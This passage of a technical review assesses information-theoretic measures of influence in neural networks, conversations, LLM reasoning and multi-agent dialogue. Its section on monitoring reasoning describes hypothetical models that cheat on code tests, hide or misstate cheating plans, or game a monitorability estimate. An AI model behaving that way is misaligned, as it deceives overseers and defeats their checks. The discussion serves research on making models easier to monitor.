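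The convolutional study found that using a random 10% of the units was enough to improve accuracy significantly. Moldovan and colleagues compare this to dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, and describe transfer entropy as a smoothing factor. A smaller learning rate or gradually shrinking the weights might have a similar effect. Showing that transfer entropy had found the units that drive the output would require switching off units with high and low transfer entropy and comparing how much performance drops.

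### Looking for a late jump in generalization

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data after a model has already fitted its training data. In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of it in a tensor network, a chain of small arrays of numbers, with one array per input feature. The model has a "mask" for each class, which gives every feature a value between −1 and 1. The researchers recorded these values after each sweep, one pass of updates along the chain and back.

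They trained one model to distinguish dresses, sneakers and bags in images reduced to 6 × 6 pixels, and another to distinguish cropland, olive trees and grapevines in satellite data. The clothing model learned to recognize sneakers (about 90% correct on new images) and dresses, but it classified fewer than 10% of bags correctly. The satellite model mostly overfitted.

Pomarico and colleagues used the KSG estimator to calculate transfer entropy between every pair of masks, with histories of 1 to 10 sweeps. The models differed most clearly in transfer from the sneaker mask to the dress mask, which was 1.52 standard deviations higher than transfer between the corresponding satellite masks. They call this statistically significant, but the usual threshold is 1.96, and 1.52 was the highest of 60 comparisons. The difference rose to 2.78 standard deviations when they included only the features with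 the strongest mask values. They compared the two tasks with each other rather than with surrogate data.

They conclude that the sneaker mask drives the dress mask. The sneaker mask took shape a few sweeps earlier, but the same training process changes both masks, and they share every array in the chain except one. Trends alone can produce false transfer, as they did for the unrelated learning agents that Papadopoulos and Psannis studied. A better test would be to hold the sneaker mask fixed and see whether the dress mask still develops.

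Transfer entropy also doesn't show when the jump happened, because the calculation pools the whole run. That evidence came from O-information, which for three variables is redundancy minus synergy:

Ω = I(F₁;F₂) − I(F₁;F₂|F₃)

where the F are the model's scores for the three classes. In the clothing model, O-information jumped from negative to positive around sweep 8 or 9, when accuracy improved. In the satellite model it stayed negative even after that model's own transition, around sweep 46. With one model for each task, this is a reason to test O-information on more models rather than evidence that it detects grokking in general.

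### Semantic transfer entropy

Text has a natural order, and a language model can supply the probabilities that an analyst would otherwise have to estimate from counts. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) proposes Massey's directed information as the natural measure for text that a model generates token by token. Bai also argues that next-token prediction is prediction in Granger's sense and involves no intervention.

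In June 2026, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, introduced semantic transfer entropy to measure how much one person's messages improve the prediction of another person's next message. If X is the source, Y the target and Z everyone else in the conversation, it is

STE(X→Y) = average of [ log₂ p(y | pasts of Y, X and Z) − log₂ p(y | pasts of Y and Z) ]

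where y is the target's next message. This is conditional transfer entropy with a language model's probabilities. Dividing by the number of tokens in the message gives bits per token. For example, if a ten-token reply has a probability of 2⁻³⁰ when the model can use the source's messages and 2⁻⁴⁰ when it can't, the value is 1 bit per token.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Give the model the whole conversation, including the target's next message, and add up the log-probabilities of that message's tokens.
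2. Repeat this with the same text, but block attention from those tokens to the source's recent messages.
3. Subtract the second total from the first and divide by the number of tokens.
4. Average over the target's messages.

Goodall and colleagues block attention to the source's messages rather than deleting them, because deletion would also change the position of everything after them and how the model represents it. The block is incomplete because the target's earlier replies can still attend to the source's messages, and the new message can attend to those replies. Some of the source's content may therefore reach the prediction indirectly, which would make the estimate too low.

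Goodall and colleagues used a small language model, LLaMA 3.2-3B, on three collections of conversations.

| Conversations | Direction | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 synthetic dialogues | From open-minded ("flexible") speakers | 0.52 |
| | From rigid speakers | 0.46 |
| 300 requests for charitable donations | From persuader to listener | 1.70 |
| | From listener to persuader | 0.05 |
| 133 therapy sessions | From therapist to client, low-quality sessions | 1.62 |
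| | From therapist to client, high-quality sessions | 0.76 |

The synthetic dialogues show only that the measure responds to a difference in style. The language model GPT-5-nano wrote both sides of each dialogue from a single prompt, so there were no separate speakers to influence each other.

The therapy result fits the theory behind motivational interviewing, a style in which the therapist should draw out the client's own reasons for change. But only 23 sessions were of low quality, and the difference narrowly missed significance with one of two other language models (p = 0.055). Transfer entropy from the therapist also correlated weakly and negatively with how much clients talked about changing (−0.18).

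In the donation requests, transfer entropy was higher from the persuader than from the listener in 98% of conversations, and estimates using two other language models showed a similar asymmetry. But transfer entropy didn't predict whether the listener donated (p = 0.84), and it was lower when the persuader told a personal story. A story may persuade someone to donate without making their next message easier to predict.

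Blocking attention may itself account for part of this asymmetry. In a separate test on student essays, Goodall and colleagues measured how much information two premises provide about a claim. Their estimates were 5.4 to 5.8 bits per token higher when they blocked attention than when they deleted the premises. With blocking, either premise alone appeared to provide over 6.5 bits per token, but both together provided only 6.7. This suggests that blocking everything before the claim disrupts the model, and that access to any text removes most of the disruption.

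Goodall and colleagues argue that this can't affect semantic transfer entropy, because both runs use text of the same length. But the blocked runs in the essay test were also the same length as each other. If the persuader speaks first, blocking the persuader's messages leaves the model almost no context for predicting the listener's first reply. This would fit the finding that transfer from the persuader was highest early in the conversation. One could check this by blocking an irrelevant passage of the same length in the same place.

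The choice also affected their decomposition of the essays. The average synergy between two premises was 0.32 bits per token with deletion but −0.09 with blocking. Unrelated premises from other essays had a higher synergy than the real ones, 0.51 bits, so a positive value is weak evidence that two premises jointly support a claim.

### An intervention on the model, not on the writers

Semantic transfer entropy uses a language model to estimate influence between writers. Blocking a message intervenes only on the model that scores the conversation. The person who wrote the reply had still read the message, so the masked run doesn't show what they would have written without it.

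Suppose two friends have watched the same football match. One writes that the penalty was unfair, and the other replies that the referee was terrible. The first message makes the reply easier to predict, so the value is positive, although the second friend might have complained anyway. The match is a common cause missing from the model's input. Goodall and colleagues acknowledge that a causal interpretation requires no such hidden causes, a stationary conversation and good enough predictions from the model.

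To measure information flow between people, an experimenter would have to choose at random which message the target receives, then compare the replies. The experiment is much easier with a language model as the target. If the same model writes and scores the reply, blocking a message changes what the writer can read, so the result shows how much the reply depends on that message, apart from indirect paths and any disruption from the blocking itself.

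### How much a reasoning step reveals about the answer

Researchers have applied the same idea to written reasoning, where the source is the reasoning so far and the target is the final answer. Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, starts from the conditional mutual information between the reasoning and the answer, given the question. To estimate how much each step contributes, Guo gives a model the question and the first k steps and measures its uncertainty about each token of the answer. The information gained from a step is the drop in average uncertainty when that step is added.

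Guo used mathematics problems from the MATH collection. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B wrote the solutions, and a separate model, Qwen3-8B, did the scoring. Uncertainty fell steadily in solutions with correct answers. Solutions with wrong answers were longer on average, and their uncertainty fell less, stayed flat or rose. In solutions written by humans, uncertainty dropped sharply in the first few steps and then levelled off.

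These patterns are averages over many problems, so they don't show how well the measure can identify a single wrong solution. A model can also have low uncertainty about a wrong answer. Guo also measured the probability of the correct answer and found no consistent difference between correct and incorrect solutions. The method needs the correct answer as input, which limits its use in practice.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, measure how uncertain the model was when it wrote each step. They call this step entropy, the sum of the entropies of the step's tokens. It limits how much the step Sⱼ can reveal about the answer A:

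I(Sⱼ; A | all other steps) ≤ H(Sⱼ | earlier steps)

A step that was almost certain to come next can't add much information, but a surprising step may also add little because it may be irrelevant. Li and colleagues also propose dividing a step's score by its number of tokens, since long steps otherwise score higher. The limit set by predictability applies only to the total score before this division.

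To test the measure, they replaced the lowest-entropy 80% of steps with a marker and had the model give its final answer from what remained. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the full and the shortened reasoning.

| Model | MATH-500, full | MATH-500, shortened | AIME 2024, full | AIME 2024, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 88.2 | 88.2 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 84.4 | 82.2 | 65.5 | 58.6 |
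| Qwen3-8B | 91.4 | 91.1 | 79.3 | 81.5 |

The shortened reasoning had 27% to 45% fewer tokens on these two tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each decline of about seven points is a difference of two problems.

Low-entropy steps therefore seem largely dispensable once the reasoning is complete. The evidence that entropy is a good way to choose which steps to remove is weaker. In a test on 50 problems, accuracy held until Li and colleagues had removed 80% of the low-entropy steps, but it began to fall when they removed 40% of steps at random. However, the low-entropy steps were short, so 80% of them contained only about 40% of the tokens, roughly the same share as 40% of steps chosen at random. The two methods may therefore differ much less when they remove the same amount of text. Removing the highest-entropy steps, by contrast, reduced accuracy immediately.

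### Why a high value doesn't prove that the model used a step

Suppose a model chooses between two answers at random in its first step, repeats its choice in the fifth step and then gives that answer. Given only the question, the fifth step provides 1 bit about the answer. But the model may be copying the answer from the first step. In that case, changing the fifth step wouldn't change the answer, and the information flow from that step would be 0.

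The model may instead be copying the fifth step, in which case changing that step would change the answer. The records are identical in both cases, and the conditional mutual information between the fifth step and the answer, given the first step, is 0. A low value therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored a step. Similarly, if the model always writes "12 × 13 = 156" correctly, the calculation has almost no entropy and so shares almost no information with the answer, but the model might get the answer wrong without it.

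Guo's method adds another gap, because one model writes the solution and another scores it. A step can help Qwen3-8B predict the answer even if GPT-4o, which wrote the step, didn't rely on it.

The causal inference is stronger when the same model writes the step and the answer, and the analyst conditions on the question and all the earlier text. The model's internal state is then fixed, and only random sampling decides which step comes next. No hidden common cause can link the step to the answer, so their conditional mutual information equals the information flow from the step to the answer. Estimating it requires sampling many versions of the step from the same point and letting the model continue from each one. A positive value shows that the text of the step affects the answer, but not that the model follows the argument in it. Halder and colleagues decompose the information in steps into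 redundant and unique parts, but this doesn't remove the need for the sampling experiment.

### Monitoring reasoning with mutual information

Developers also want to know whether they can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. This is a question about prediction, so mutual information suits it better. If some of the programs a model writes cheat on their tests, a monitor's accuracy at identifying them from the reasoning sets a minimum for how much information the reasoning contains about which programs cheat. A classifier's accuracy set the same kind of minimum for the activations that Venkatesh and colleagues studied.

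*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) derives a minimum of this kind, using the mutual information between reasoning and output given the prompt. It also argues, in a set of proofs, that training a model to increase an estimate of this mutual information generally makes the model easier to monitor. The estimate is a lower bound called InfoNCE, which depends on how well one can match reasoning to its own output among several candidates. With eight candidates, it can't exceed log₂ 8 = 3 bits, even if the true value is higher. A model might also raise the estimate by copying its output into its reasoning, which the paper analyses separately.

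High mutual information doesn't mean the reasoning is honest. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) considers a simplified case in which the reasoning either states a plan to cheat or doesn't, and the code either cheats or doesn't. The table gives the mutual information for four ways a model could behave.

| Behaviour | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Half the time it plans to cheat and does; otherwise it does neither | 1 bit |
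| Half the time it plans to cheat but doesn't; otherwise it cheats without saying so | 1 bit |
| It always plans to cheat and does | 0 |
| It always cheats without saying so | 0 |

In the second row, the reasoning is misleading every time, but a monitor that knew the pattern could predict the code perfectly. In the third row, the model is completely open, but the reasoning has no uncertainty left to reduce. A developer therefore needs to look at how often each combination occurs as well as the number of bits.

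*Monitorability Is Trainable* also distinguishes two ways training can make a model easier to monitor. A model that used to cheat silently may start to disclose its plan, or it may stop cheating. The second change is usually better, but if the model never cheats, the mutual information in this simplified setup falls to 0.

### Influence between language-model agents

Researchers can choose which language models talk to each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses this to measure a partner's influence as the difference between how a model behaves with that partner and how it behaves with a copy of itself.

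Claude Haiku strongly influenced whether its partners used boldface, referred to their role as an AI and tried to end the conversation. Style passed from one model to another more readily than meaning. Changing the partner is an intervention, so these results are better evidence of influence than a positive semantic transfer entropy. But the comparison covers everything the partner does, so it doesn't identify which message had the effect.

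The results are expressed as differences in behaviour rather than in bits, but one could convert them into an information flow by assigning partners at random, as with the two activations in the Paris and Rome example.

Transfer entropy would be harder to interpret in these conversations because the variety of words in the replies fell steadily from turn to turn, and such drift can make one series appear to influence another when it doesn't. An experimenter can find the effect of a particular message by rewinding the conversation to that message, replacing it with one from another conversation and letting the agent reply again.
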